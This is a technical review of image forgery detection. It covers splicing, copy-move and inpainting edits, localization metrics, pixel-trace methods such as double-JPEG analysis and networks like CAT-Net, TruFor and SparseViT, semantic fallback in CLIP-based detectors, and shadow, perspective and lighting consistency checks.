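# Semantic and knowledge-driven reasoning in image forgery detection

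## Pixel traces, scene errors and how detection is measured

Image forgery detection is the branch of digital forensics that tries to determine whether someone has altered a photograph, and where. Newsrooms, courts, insurers and scientific journal editors all have a use for it. For decades most methods have been statistical. Cameras and file formats leave regular patterns in a photo's pixel values, and editing tends to disturb those patterns in ways that software can measure. Generative models have made this approach harder, since some of them rewrite every pixel of a picture to change one corner of it. Some researchers have therefore turned to what the picture shows, checking whether the shadows are consistent, the objects are well formed and the situation makes sense. Much of this newer work relies on language models that accept images as input.

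Most of what follows uses one invented example, a photo of a street on a bright summer afternoon. Someone has edited the photo to add a man in a heavy coat on the pavement.

### Ways to forge a picture

The oldest way to add a person to a photo is splicing, which means cutting them out of another photo and pasting them in. Every pixel outside their outline stays the same. Copy-move takes the pasted material from the same photo, so that one passer-by appears twice. The instructions in *THEMIS* (2026), a test of language models on fraud in scientific papers, classify a forgery as copy-move if it contains any duplicated region. Marking only the pasted copy can mislead whoever interprets the picture. *Can Image Splicing and Copy-Move Forgery Be Detected by the Same Model?* (Nandi and Natarajan, 2026) gives the example of a peaceful protest into which a forger has pasted a duplicated act of violence.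 Its system therefore labels each pixel as untouched, source (the original region) or target (the pasted copy).

Inpainting needs no donor photo. The user marks a region and types a description of the man, and a generative model fills the region in. The model regenerates the entire image in the process, although only the marked region changes in meaning. How the software saves the result matters a great deal for forensics, and *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of about 272,000 such edits, distinguishes two cases. The software can paste the marked region back into the original file, as Adobe Firefly does, which makes the result a splice at the pixel level. Or it can save the whole regenerated picture, which is called full regeneration. The shopfronts then look the same as before, but any pixel in them may have a new value. In one of the dataset's examples, the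 user asked only for a pair of skis, but the skier's teeth, sunglasses and beard also changed slightly.

Instruction-based editors don't require the user to mark the area to change. The user writes "add a man in a coat outside the bakery" and the model returns a new picture, usually by regenerating the whole image. In *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built the PIXAR benchmark with current models such as GPT-image-1.5 and Gemini 3. They had to discard results in which the model had repainted large areas outside the requested edit. The benchmark's eight types of edit include adding an object, removing it, recolouring it, and swapping it for another of the same kind.

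### Detection, localization and their scores

Detection determines whether an image has been forged, and localization marks the pixels or regions that changed. A system can succeed at one and fail at the other, for instance by correctly calling a street photo forged but marking the wrong pedestrian. Some systems use separate components for the two tasks. In *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?* (Udayanga, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one model gives the verdict and a rough box, and a second model draws the exact outline only if the verdict is "tampered".

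To see how researchers score an outline, suppose the street photo has 10,000 pixels and the added man covers 100 of them. A localizer marks 80 pixels, of which 60 belong to him, so it has wrongly marked 20 authentic pixels and missed 40 edited ones.

| Measure | Definition | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the marked pixels that are edited | 60 / 80 = 75% |
| Recall, or true-positive rate | Share of the edited pixels that the localizer marked | 60 / 100 = 60% |
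| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 67% |
| IoU (intersection over union) | Overlap divided by the combined area | 60 / (60 + 20 + 40) = 50% |
| False-positive rate | Share of the authentic pixels that the localizer marked | 20 / 9,900 = 0.2% |

On a single image, F1 and IoU always rank two outlines the same way, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). *DINO-FIL* (2026), which presents a localizer for inpainted regions, points out that average F1 and average IoU over many images can rank models differently. For example, a model with an IoU of 50 percent on each of two images averages 50 percent IoU and 67 percent F1. A model with an IoU of 100 percent on one image and 10 percent on the other averages 55 percent IoU and 59 percent F1. Small differences between published averages therefore deserve little weight.

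All the figures in the table depend on a threshold. Localizers give each pixel a probability, and researchers usually count the pixel as edited if that probability is above 0.5. AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives, doesn't depend on a single threshold because the curve covers all of them. For detection, AUC is the chance that a random forged image scores above a random authentic one, so guessing gives 50 percent. If two forgeries score 0.9 and 0.6 and two authentic photos score 0.7 and 0.2, the forgery scores higher in three of the four pairings, and the AUC is 75 percent.

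Pixel-level AUC overstates how well a localizer performs. If a localizer gives its highest scores to a 500-pixel blob that contains the whole man, it wrongly includes only 4 percent of the authentic pixels. Its AUC is therefore at least 96 percent, but its IoU is 20 percent and its F1 is 33 percent. For this reason, *A Unified Framework for Image Manipulation Localization Under Multi-Type Weak Supervision* (2026) reports only F1. *IMDL-BenCo* (2024), a benchmark and shared code base for the field, also calls AUC overoptimistic and prefers F1. It criticizes IoU as well for handling small edited regions poorly, but this is less convincing because IoU and F1 always rank any two outlines of the same image in the same order. The choice of measure can also change which method ranks higher. The localization network in *OCBI* (2026) beat its baseline on F1 in all five test sets but had a lower average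 AUC across them.

For whole-image detection the preference is reversed, and Mareen and colleagues use AUC because some detectors label nearly everything fake and still get a high F1. In an extreme case from the PIXAR results, the detector AntifakePrompt caught 99.9 percent of the forged images, for an F1 of 91.7 percent on that class, but recognised almost none of the authentic ones. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 45.9 percent.

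A detector's false-positive rate matters most where forgeries are rare. If 10 of a newsroom's 1,000 incoming photos are forged, a detector that catches nine of them and has a false-positive rate of 5 percent also raises about 50 false alarms. Authentic photos also go through resizing, compression and retouching, and a detector may be reacting to that processing. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) tests for this with authentic photos whose processing matches that of the forgeries. A detector that responds only to processing has an AUC close to 50 percent on this test, even if its ordinary AUC is high.

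Every localization score also needs a true region to compare with, and when a model regenerates the whole image, it is unclear what that region is. Benchmarks usually use the area the user selected. Shang and colleagues object that many pixels inside that area barely change, while visible changes, such as a halo of altered light, extend outside it. They instead compute the difference between the original and edited pictures and count a pixel as edited if the difference exceeds a small threshold. Scores under these labels are low. Their best model reaches an IoU of 19.3 percent, and ten people who drew boxes around suspected edits in a sample of the images reached 10.7 percent. The labels partly explain the low scores, since a hand-drawn box cannot follow an edit pixel by pixel. IoU scores from PIXAR therefore measure something different from those on benchmarks that use selected areas.

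### Two kinds of evidence

A pixel trace is a statistical mark that a camera, file format, editing step or generator leaves in the pixel values, unrelated to what the picture shows. Sensor noise and JPEG compression marks are the standard examples. In *Can We Get Rid of Handcrafted Feature Extractors?*, Su, Ma and colleagues (2024) call these features "non-semantic" and explain that they stay consistent from one patch to the next unless someone has manipulated the image. A localizer can therefore search for the patch that differs from the others without knowing what the patch shows.

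A scene error is something in the depicted scene that conflicts with physics, with how objects are built or with the context. Errors of light and geometry include shadows that a single sun could not cast and parallel lines that do not converge where they should. Errors of object plausibility include a hand with six fingers or a bicycle chain that connects to nothing. Errors of context occur when each thing is plausible by itself but the combination is wrong.

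In the street photo, a trace detector would compare the noise and compression in the man's pixels with those in the pavement around him. A shadow check would test whether the sun could cast both his shadow and those of the lamp posts from a single position. A context check would look for details that don't fit the scene, such as his heavy coat when the people around him are in short sleeves.

These checks can fail independently. If the forger took the man from a second photo of the same street, shot a minute later, the shadows will agree and only the pixel traces can reveal the edit. If an instruction-based editor regenerated the whole picture, the noise may be uniform while the shadow still points the wrong way. A heavy coat in July is unusual but possible, so a context error like this justifies a closer look but proves much less than an impossible shadow. Pixel traces can also have innocent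 causes, such as a messaging service recompressing the file.

### Vision-language models

Context checks were not practical before vision-language models, because nobody can write rules for every coat, season and street. A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey since extended to cover 2026, describes a common design with three parts. A vision encoder turns the patches of a picture into lists of numbers. A small network called a projector converts these into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the converted patches together with the user's question and writes an answer. In the newest families, including Gemini, Claude and GPT, one network is trained on text and images together, and the separate projector is smaller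 or absent.

A good answer about an image is weak evidence that the model relied much on the image. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, connected an image encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model of 743 billion, through a projector of 50 million, and trained only the projector. The combined model answered 56.8 percent of questions correctly on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images. With the images removed, it still answered 42.3 percent correctly, where guessing would give about 12 percent. The same caution applies when a model writes a confident paragraph about a forged shadow.

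Many encoders derive from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying texts (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has one encoder that converts pictures into lists of numbers and another that does the same for texts. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pictures with their texts and adjusted both encoders so that the lists became similar for true pairs and dissimilar for mismatched ones. CLIP works zero-shot, meaning on tasks for which it had no training. To sort photos into categories, a user writes a short caption for each category and picks the one whose list is closest to the photo's. With this method, CLIP equalled a standard classifier on ImageNet, a large photo-sorting benchmark, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples used to train the classifier.

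This training gave CLIP little reason to register how the added man got into the picture, since "People on a sunny street" is a good caption with or without him. *Rethinking VLMs for Image Forgery Detection and Localization* (Guo, Cui and Hong, 2026) describes this as a bias toward semantic plausibility over authenticity. The paper compares a photo of a parade with a version to which someone had added a person, and CLIP's numbers for the two had a similarity of 98.5 percent. A second pair, in which a cat had been replaced, gave 96.3 percent. These are only two pairs, and nearly identical pictures should get similar numbers anyway. The open question is whether the small remaining difference carries a usable sign of forgery.

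Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task, evidently makes this possible. It can adjust the whole model or only part of it. Guo and colleagues started their detector from CLIP's encoder and trained it on labelled forgeries. It then correctly classified 99.7 percent of the test images in SID-Set, a benchmark of real, tampered and fully synthetic pictures. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, which makes them easier to classify than images from elsewhere. Fine-tuning also helps with some tasks more than others. When Lee and colleagues trained their projector on 1,000 further examples of a single visual task, its score for judging visual similarity rose from 57.8 to 84.4 percent, while its score for counting rose from 40.0 to 45.8 percent.

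### What the dispute is about

Researchers disagree about which evidence forgery detectors should use. Su and colleagues argue that existing localizers rely too heavily on image content, because forgeries in the standard datasets tend to move or delete whole objects, and that this reliance fails on unfamiliar manipulations. They designed their network to suppress content. *Impostor* (2026), a benchmark of realistic AI edits, instead finds fault with methods built around compression mismatches and abrupt borders, which become less effective when a generator blends its edits into the whole image. It argues for using semantic structure and pixel traces together.

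The other disagreement is about what language adds. An editor can check a written claim that the man's shadow points left while the others point right, but can't check a score of 0.87 in the same way. Whether language also makes the verdict more accurate is a separate question. Guo and colleagues found that what vision-language models had learned before fine-tuning contributed little to detection or localization, though a finished outline of the altered area improved the explanation. Udayanga and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning its way to correct verdicts and report the highest detection accuracy among the methods they compared, on four datasets whose training portions the model had seen. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns knowledge a model already has, while the second concerns a skill it learns in training.

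This has led to four approaches. One relies on pixel traces alone. Another checks whether light, shadow and perspective are physically consistent. A third uses language models to apply world knowledge about objects and context, and the most recent gives those models forensic tools so that they can use measurements as well as visible content. The choice among them depends on four disputed questions: whether pixel traces survive generative editing, whether edited images still contain visible errors, whether language models can detect those errors, and whether written reasoning improves the verdict.

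## The case for relying on pixel traces alone

A forgery can show a plausible scene, such as a street photo with a man in a T-shirt added from another shot of the same street. Many authentic news photos, meanwhile, look absurd. On this view, the content of a picture is no evidence of whether someone edited it, and only pixel traces unrelated to the content can prove that someone did.

A second argument is that segmentation networks, which are designed to outline the objects in a photo, learn the content of their training set. Researchers often reused these networks to find edited regions because the two tasks are similar. If the people who made a training set often pasted in birds, a network can score well by marking birds. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2021), who raise this objection in *Image Manipulation Detection by Multi-View Multi-Scale Supervision*, cite a network trained on the CASIAv2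 forgeries that did well on CASIAv1, which has the same origin, but poorly on COVERAGE, which does not.

### Where the traces come from

*Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (Kwon, Nam and colleagues, 2021) describes how traces arise in the camera. Small manufacturing flaws make some elements of the sensor respond more strongly than others. An element that is 1 percent too sensitive reads 101 where it should read 100, and 202 where it should read 200, in every photo the camera takes. These deviations form a fixed pattern across the frame. If a forger pastes in a man from another camera's photo, his pixels carry that camera's pattern. If the forger moves him from the left of a photo to the right, his pixels still carry the pattern of the left side.

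Interpolation leaves a different kind of regularity. A mosaic of filters covers the sensor, so each element records only red, green or blue, and the camera computes the two missing colours from neighbouring elements. Two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photo are therefore estimates, arranged in a repeating pattern.

Resizing, or resampling, adds a similar pattern. If software stretches a row of pixels with the values 10, 20 and 40 by simple averaging, the row becomes 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, and every second value is the mean of its neighbours. Real software uses more complex formulas, but pixel values still depend on their neighbours in a pattern that repeats at regular intervals. Forgers often have to resize or rotate a pasted figure to make it fit, which gives the figure a pattern that its surroundings lack.

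### What happens when software saves a JPEG twice

JPEG compression leaves the trace that is easiest to work through by hand. The software cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 coefficients, which give the strength of 64 patterns of light and dark. It divides each coefficient by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. When someone opens the file, the software multiplies the stored number by the step size. Larger step sizes make the file smaller but lose more detail.

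When the software saves a coefficient of 37 with a step of 10, it stores 4 (3.7 rounded), which comes back as 40. If it then saves the picture again with a step of 7, it stores 6 (5.71 rounded), which comes back as 42. If it had saved the original coefficient only once, with a step of 7, it would have stored 5 (5.29 rounded), which comes back as 35.

After the first save every coefficient is a multiple of 10, and this limits what the second save can produce:

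| After the first save | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 7 | 0 | 1.43 | 2.86 | 4.29 | 5.71 | 7.14 | 8.57 | 10 |
| Whole number stored | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

The numbers 2, 5 and 8 never occur, and the gaps repeat at 12, 15, 18 and so on. Kwon and colleagues explain that, in general, the pattern's period is the first step divided by the greatest common divisor of the two steps, which here is 10 / 1 = 10.

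Suppose the camera saved the street photo with a step of 10, and the forger pasted in the man and saved the result with a step of 7. The pavement was saved both times, so a count of its coefficients shows the gaps. The man probably comes from a JPEG file too, but his old 8 × 8 grid lines up with the new one in only one of 64 possible positions. In the other 63, each new block overlaps several old ones, and its coefficients are no longer multiples of the old step. His region then looks as if it had been saved only once, with values such as 35 filling the gaps.

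A single coefficient of 35 proves nothing, because the evidence comes from counts over many blocks. Opening the file also rounds pixel values, and some cameras and programs round coefficients differently, so real gaps are less clean than those in the table. Two saves with the same step leave no gaps. A fine first step followed by a coarse second one leaves very little trace. With steps of 2 and then 7, every whole number occurs, and the only sign is that these numbers alternately receive three and four of the earlier values. Heavy recompression by a messaging service can weaken the evidence in the same way.

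### Three networks that learned to use traces

Early forensic programs used handwritten formulas to test for one pixel pattern at a time. Between 2021 and 2022, three networks instead learned the patterns from examples, and later work still uses these networks for comparison.

CAT-Net, the network of Kwon and colleagues, specializes in compression traces. The four ordinary networks they tried could not learn from pixels whether an image had been saved once or twice. All four labelled every test image as saved once, for an accuracy of 54 percent. CAT-Net therefore reads the stored coefficients from the file. It turns them into 21 yes-or-no maps, one for each size from 0 to 20, with anything larger counted as 20. These maps let the network count the values while keeping their locations. After training on about a million images, this part of CAT-Net could tell one save from two with 93.9 percent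 accuracy. A second part examines the ordinary colour image.

CAT-Net's results depended heavily on whether there was a first compression to find. GRIP is a set of 80 copy-move forgeries whose makers tried to leave no traces. CAT-Net reached an F1 of 76.5 percent on it, and the best of ten other methods reached 11.0 percent. Without the compression part, CAT-Net scored 9.5 percent. On CoMoFoD, whose originals had never been compressed, the full network managed only 14.0 percent, and the colour part did better without the compression part. (These scores are lenient, since they count either the predicted map or its inverse, whichever fits better.)

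One branch of MVSS-Net, from Chen and colleagues, is designed to remove the image's content with a trainable filter that subtracts from each pixel the value predicted from its neighbours. This leaves mainly fine noise, which may differ between, for example, a pasted man and the pavement around him. Noise is little help against copy-move forgery because the pasted material comes from the same photo, so a second branch learns to detect the faint seam around an edited region.

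Unlike many earlier localizers, the network also trains on authentic photos. Chen and colleagues found that those localizers marked large areas of untouched pictures as forged. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in an extended version, *MVSS-Net*, that the network resists compression, blur and screenshots better than earlier networks.

In *TruFor*, Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) trained the first stage of their trace detector on authentic photos alone (24,757 from 1,475 camera models) so that the detector would not depend on a particular kind of forgery. This stage turns a photo into a noise pattern. They trained it on small patches, each altered by one of 512 combinations of resizing, compression and changes in brightness or contrast. It learned to give two patches similar patterns only if they came from the same camera model, the same position in the frame and the same editing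 history. A pasted object usually differs from its background in at least one of these three, so its noise pattern should differ too.

A later stage combines the noise pattern with the colour image and marks the anomalies. Authentic regions can also have unusual statistics, so TruFor produces a second map that estimates where the first is reliable. Guillaro and colleagues then tested the two inputs separately on 1,000 edited photos. The table gives F1 in percent, with the best threshold chosen for each photo:

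| Input | Original files | Resized | Resized and recompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise pattern only | 97.4 | 92.5 | 64.9 |
| Colour image only | 91.7 | 78.0 | 75.6 |
| Both | 98.2 | 93.7 | 76.5 |

On files straight from the editor, the noise pattern alone did almost as well as both inputs together. After resizing and recompression, which social networks routinely apply, it did worse than the colour image. This counts against using noise alone, and Guillaro and colleagues recommend combining low-level and high-level evidence. It does not prove that content explains the difference, because a colour image also contains seams and other traces. All three networks also need some of the original pixels to survive the edit, which full regeneration does not guarantee.

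### Sparse comparisons between patches

CAT-Net and MVSS-Net rely on extractors that people designed for particular traces. Su and colleagues designed SparseViT to find such traces by itself, on the assumption that traces and meaning are spread differently over a picture. To recognise a man, a network has to combine many patches, since a sleeve or a shoe means little by itself. Traces should be much the same everywhere in an untouched photo, so comparing a few patches is enough to expose an edited one. If so, a network limited to a few comparisons should still find traces but have trouble recognising objects.

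The comparisons take place in a step called attention, in which every patch exchanges information with every other patch. For a grid of 32 × 32 patches, this means about a million pairings. SparseViT divides the patches into groups and allows exchange only within a group. Its strictest setting uses 64 groups of 16 patches, which leaves about 16,000 pairings. Later layers use fewer, larger groups. Su and colleagues mixed group sizes so that the network would keep some information about content, and the mixture did better on average than any single size they tried.

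To measure the effect, they started from a network with ordinary attention and changed two things. One was the attention. The other was the output stage, which in the new version learns how much weight to give to each layer's findings. COVERAGE is a demanding test for this purpose because its copy-move scenes contain genuine objects that resemble the forged ones. NIST16 is a set of carefully made forgeries of several types. The scores are F1 in percent:

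| Version | COVERAGE | NIST16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, old output stage | 37.8 | 32.6 |
| Sparse attention, old output stage | 48.5 | 35.5 |
| Ordinary attention, new output stage | 47.3 | 33.8 |
| Sparse attention, new output stage | 51.3 | 38.4 |

Sparse attention therefore does not account for all of the rise from 37.8 to 51.3 percent on COVERAGE and from 32.6 to 38.4 percent on NIST16. On COVERAGE, the new output stage, which does not suppress content, gained nearly as much by itself. Sparse attention still helped on both sets with either output stage, which is reasonable support for the idea. In the same experiments, adding a hand-designed noise filter of the type MVSS-Net uses to the version with ordinary attention and the new output stage lowered its COVERAGE score from 47.3 to 37.5 percent.

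In a later test, *EARG-Net* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed only SparseViT's result on COVERAGE, measuring 48.7 percent, close to the original figure. On a cleaned version of NIST16, SparseViT scored 1.1 percent and TruFor 32.0 percent. A score as low as 1.1 percent could come from a badly placed threshold or a faulty set-up as easily as from SparseViT's design, so the NIST16 gain is unconfirmed.

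Yu and colleagues' detector, which uses more than pixel traces, scored 75.5 and 58.9 percent on the two sets. It hides small patches along the edges in a picture, has an inpainting model fill them in from their surroundings, and looks for places where the result differs from the original. An inserted object tends to look different after inpainting because the surroundings do not predict it. The detector's advantage did not extend to CASIAv1, where it reached 49.8 percent and SparseViT reached 81.9 percent.

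### Semantic fallback in detectors built on CLIP

The newest evidence against relying on content comes from whole-image detection. Many current detectors are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on real and fake images. CLIP was trained to register what a picture shows. Ideally, fine-tuning would change its numerical representations of images so that fakes are near other fakes. In *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that pictures of the same person are still near each other. They call this semantic fallback. When the traces are faint or unfamiliar, the detector relies on the content groups it inherited from CLIP.

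They measure the grouping with a similarity gap:

gap = average similarity of two images of the same person − average similarity of two images of different people

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. If pairs of the same person average 0.8 and pairs of different people average 0.4, the gap between the averages is 0.4. A detector that ignored identity would have a gap near zero.

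Shuai and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated face videos. On test images from that collection, the gap in the last layer shrank slightly, from 0.333 to 0.317. On two collections the detector had not seen, the gap grew from 0.385 to 0.398 and from 0.392 to 0.413. These changes are small, and fine-tuning left the grouping almost intact.

Grouping by person could still be harmless if the detector based its decisions on something else. Shuai and colleagues therefore identified the directions in CLIP's output that separate one person from another, and calculated how much of each image's list of numbers lay along them. The share was higher on average for images that the detector got wrong. They then removed part of this content from the lists produced by an unmodified CLIP and trained a simple classifier on what remained. Its scores on the two unseen collections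 rose in every case, but by no more than 1.4 percentage points. The two tests suggest that content interferes with detection, though the direct effect in the second was slight.

Their full remedy builds the removal into training. An unmodified copy of CLIP runs alongside the detector. In each of the last four layers, a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds the 64 directions along which the copy's numbers vary most. The method takes these to be the content directions. It then subtracts part of whatever the detector has along them:

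new features = old features − λ × (the part of the old features along the content directions)

The subtraction strength λ lies between 0 and 1. In a toy case with one content direction and one other, a λ of 0.75 changes features of (8, 3) to (2, 3), so content no longer dominates. The detector sets λ separately for each image and layer, and subtracts more where content makes up a larger share of the features.

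With this step, the new detector reached an average AUC of 96.3 percent on face forgeries and an average accuracy of 96.3 percent on fully synthetic images, compared with 93.4 and 93.6 percent for strong earlier detectors. Those detectors differ from the new one in many ways, so a fairer comparison uses the same CLIP model with and without the subtraction. The subtraction raised its average AUC on five face collections from 88.8 to 94.4 percent, and two other image encoders gained 3.9 and 4.7 points.

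It is less clear that the gain comes from removing content. When Shuai and colleagues fixed λ at 0.05, so that each of the four layers removed only a twentieth of the supposed content, average accuracy was 83.0 percent, compared with 83.9 percent at 0.8. Subtracting a single direction instead of 64 also worked nearly as well. If content were the main obstacle, removing sixteen times as much of it should probably have raised accuracy more.

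### Whether all semantic evidence misleads

These experiments show that content is a bad shortcut, but not that all semantic evidence misleads, because the content that Shuai and colleagues measured was the identity of the person in the picture. Identity has no bearing on whether someone forged the picture, so a detector that sorts faces by person is wasting its capacity. The same goes for a localizer that marks birds because its training set was full of pasted birds. None of the experiments measured the effect of removing the information needed to spot a scene error, such as a shadow that points towards the sun.

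Shuai and colleagues do not claim that detectors should discard all semantic information. Their mathematical model assumes that some useful evidence lies along the content directions, and under that assumption the best λ is always below 1. They also acknowledge that their method cannot separate harmful content from helpful content. Their method suppresses content, whereas Effort, one of the strongest earlier detectors in their comparison, preserves CLIP's main directions and learns about forgeries only in the others. On five unseen face collections, Effort averaged 91.8 percent AUC and the new method 94.5 percent, both above the 88.0 percent of ordinary fine-tuned CLIP.

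The claim that only content-free evidence can prove an edit is too strong for another reason. A pixel trace establishes that two regions have different histories. The cause may be a forged passer-by or a number plate blurred by a picture desk, and someone has to look at the content to know which. An impossible shadow, measured carefully, would prove that something is wrong even in a file with no usable traces left. It would also avoid the shortcut that Shuai and colleagues describe, because the geometry of a shadow is the same whoever casts it.

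## The case for checking light, shadow and perspective

A camera projects a scene onto a flat picture by fixed rules, and light travels in straight lines. Supporters of physical checks argue that compression can't erase the resulting patterns. Saving the street photo again may remove the difference in noise between the man and the pavement, but his shadow still points the same way. The forger also has to follow the rules across the whole scene, because one sun lights the lamp posts, the parked cars and everyone on the street.

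People are poor at noticing inconsistent lighting in pictures. Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013), in *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows*, cite experiments in which viewers missed large lighting errors, even in simple scenes with clearly defined shapes. A forger may therefore leave such errors in an image without noticing.

### Parallel lines and vanishing points

Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, sets out the geometry. A point X metres to the side of the camera, Y metres above it and Z metres in front of it appears in the picture at

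x = f × X / Z and y = f × Y / Z

where f is the focal length. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels, and the kerbs of the street run straight ahead, 3 metres to the left and right of the camera and 1.5 metres below it. At a distance of 5 metres they appear 600 pixels to either side of the picture's centre and 300 pixels below it. At 10 metres the figures are 300 and 150, and at 30 metres they are 100 and 50. Both kerbs approach the centre, which is their vanishing point. A window ledge parallel to the kerbs approaches the same point from above.

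Lines that run in other directions have other vanishing points. The vanishing points of level lines, such as the edges of kerbs and ledges and the joints between paving stones, all fall on the horizon. If a forger pastes a newspaper kiosk into the street, its level edges must converge on the horizon too. If the kiosk stands parallel to the kerb, they must converge on the kerb's own vanishing point, which is a stricter test.

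### Where the shadow lines meet

A point on the edge of a shadow, the point on the object that casts it and the light source all lie on one straight line. The line stays straight in the picture unless the lens bends it. A line from the tip of a lamp post's shadow through the top of the post leads to the sun's position in the picture plane, which is usually outside the frame. The matching line for every other sunlit object must pass through the same point.

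*Photo Forensics* (Farid, 2015) demonstrates this on a city street where part of a sign's shadow falls on the wall of a building. The line joining the sign to its shadow still leads to the light, because the rule holds for any surface. Farid then pasted in a car from another photo. The result looks normal, but the lines from the car miss the point where the others meet.

Lines drawn by hand never meet exactly, so the analyst calculates the point closest to all of them. The formula minimizes the sum of the squared distances from the point to the lines:

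v = (Σ n nᵀ)⁻¹ (Σ n nᵀ p)

Here p is any point on a line, n is the unit vector at right angles to that line, and the sums run over all the lines. Suppose two lamp posts have shadow tips at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and their lines meet at (5, 10). A third line, x = 5, from a parked bicycle would pass through the same point. The added man instead gives the line x = 8. For the two lamp posts and the man, the calculation is:

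| Line | p | n | n nᵀ (rows separated by a semicolon) | n nᵀ p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lamp post | (0, 0) | (2, −1) / √5 | 0.8, −0.4; −0.4, 0.2 | (0, 0) |
| Second lamp post | (10, 0) | (2, 1) / √5 | 0.8, 0.4; 0.4, 0.2 | (8, 4) |
| Man | (8, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, 0; 0, 0 | (8, 0) |
| Sum | | | 2.6, 0; 0, 0.4 | (16, 4) |

The best point is (16 / 2.6, 4 / 0.4), or about (6.15, 10). The lamp posts' lines miss it by about 1.03 each and the man's by 1.85. With the bicycle in place of the man, the sum in the last column is (13, 4), the best point is (5, 10), and all three lines pass through it.

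Three lines can reveal a conflict but not which line is wrong, because any two of them meet somewhere. The man's line crosses the first lamp post's at (8, 16) and the second's at (8, 4). Adding the bicycle's line shows which of the four is wrong, because the other three meet at a single point.

When the sun is behind the photographer, its Z coordinate is negative, and dividing by a negative number turns its projected position upside down. If the sun's direction rises 1 unit for every 2 units behind the camera, its y is 1,000 × 1 / (−2) = −500, so the sun projects to a point 500 pixels below the centre even though it is above the horizon. The analyst has to extend each line from the object through its shadow, and the lines meet in the lower half of the picture plane. Farid warns that this odd position is not evidence of forgery. If the sun is directly above the camera, Z is zero and the lines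 are parallel.

A similar rule applies to reflections. Lines joining objects to their reflections in a flat mirror are parallel in the scene, so they must share a vanishing point in the image.

### Light direction from shading

Shadows don't help if the frame cuts a person off at the waist, but the shading on the person may still indicate the direction of the light. Johnson and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting inconsistencies in lighting*, used shading to estimate this direction from a single image. Their typical case was a composite of two people side by side, made from photos with different lighting.

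The method relies on the fact that a matte surface is brighter the more directly it faces the light. Farid (2022), in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, writes the simplest version as

I = L · N + A

where I is the brightness of a pixel, L is the direction and strength of the light, N is the direction the surface faces and A is the ambient light. A photo doesn't record N for most of a coat. At the coat's outline, however, the surface is just turning out of sight, so it faces sideways, at right angles to both the line of sight and the outline. The analyst can read that direction off the picture.

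Suppose the outline of the man's shoulder has a brightness of 130 where it faces right, 160 where it faces up and 164 halfway between. The only solution is an ambient light of 100 and a light L of (30, 60), which comes from the right at about 63 degrees above the horizontal. If the same calculation for the woman beside him gives a light from the upper left, the two people probably come from different photos. Measured brightness values are noisy, so the analyst fits L and the ambient light to many outline points by least squares.

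*Illumination Analysis in Physics-based Image Forensics* (Riess, 2017) reports that a stable estimate of the lighting needs an outline that turns through about 120 degrees. The original method also requires the outline to be of one colour and material. Riess's group regularly failed to find such outlines and developed a correction for changes of colour, but ski suits and hair can still mislead the calculation. It also fails if the light is behind the person, if the person is in the shade, or if different lamps light different people.

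Matern, Riess and Stamminger (2019), in *Gradient-Based Illumination Description for Image Forgery Detection*, dropped the outline and used the whole body. On a rounded surface, the directions in which brightness increases point towards the light on average. Small mistakes in cutting out the person then matter little, so software can find the people by itself. Matern and colleagues tested this on 450 photos of two people, in 150 of which one person came from another photo. They compared it with two detectors of pixel traces, SpliceBuster from 2015 and a neural network from 2018. The table gives AUC in percent:

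| Version of the photos | Shading | SpliceBuster | 2018 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 pixels wide or high | 77.4 | 72.6 | 69.8 |
| 960 pixels, JPEG quality 70 | 77.5 | 58.2 | 53.4 |
| 600 pixels, JPEG quality 30 | 77.2 | 54.7 | 48.3 |

This strongly supports the claim that evidence from light survives compression, although newer trace detectors would probably do better than these two. The shading method also depends heavily on the scene. On DSO-1, an older set of group photos, it scored 55.5 percent, close to guessing, while SpliceBuster scored 80.3 percent. Photographers had used a frontal flash for many of the forged images in that set, so the pasted people were lit much like their neighbours. In a third set, which included many other types of edit, software found two suitable objects to compare in only 35 percent of the images.

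### Measurement error and manual work

To apply the shadow rule, an analyst must match a point on a shadow to the point that casts it. This is easy for the tip of a lamp post but hard for the hem of a coat. Errors matter most when the lines through these pairs of points are nearly parallel. Suppose two lines start at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and meet at (5, 100), and the analyst marks a point on the first line at (0.6, 10) instead of (0.5, 10). The meeting point drops from a height of 100 to about 91.

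Kee and colleagues therefore replaced the lines with wedges. Each wedge starts at a point in the shadow and is wide enough to cover every part of the object that could have cast it. The light must lie somewhere inside. The dark side of a shirt fold also restricts the light, though only to one side of a line. Every boundary becomes an inequality,

n · x − n · p ≥ −s, with s ≥ 0

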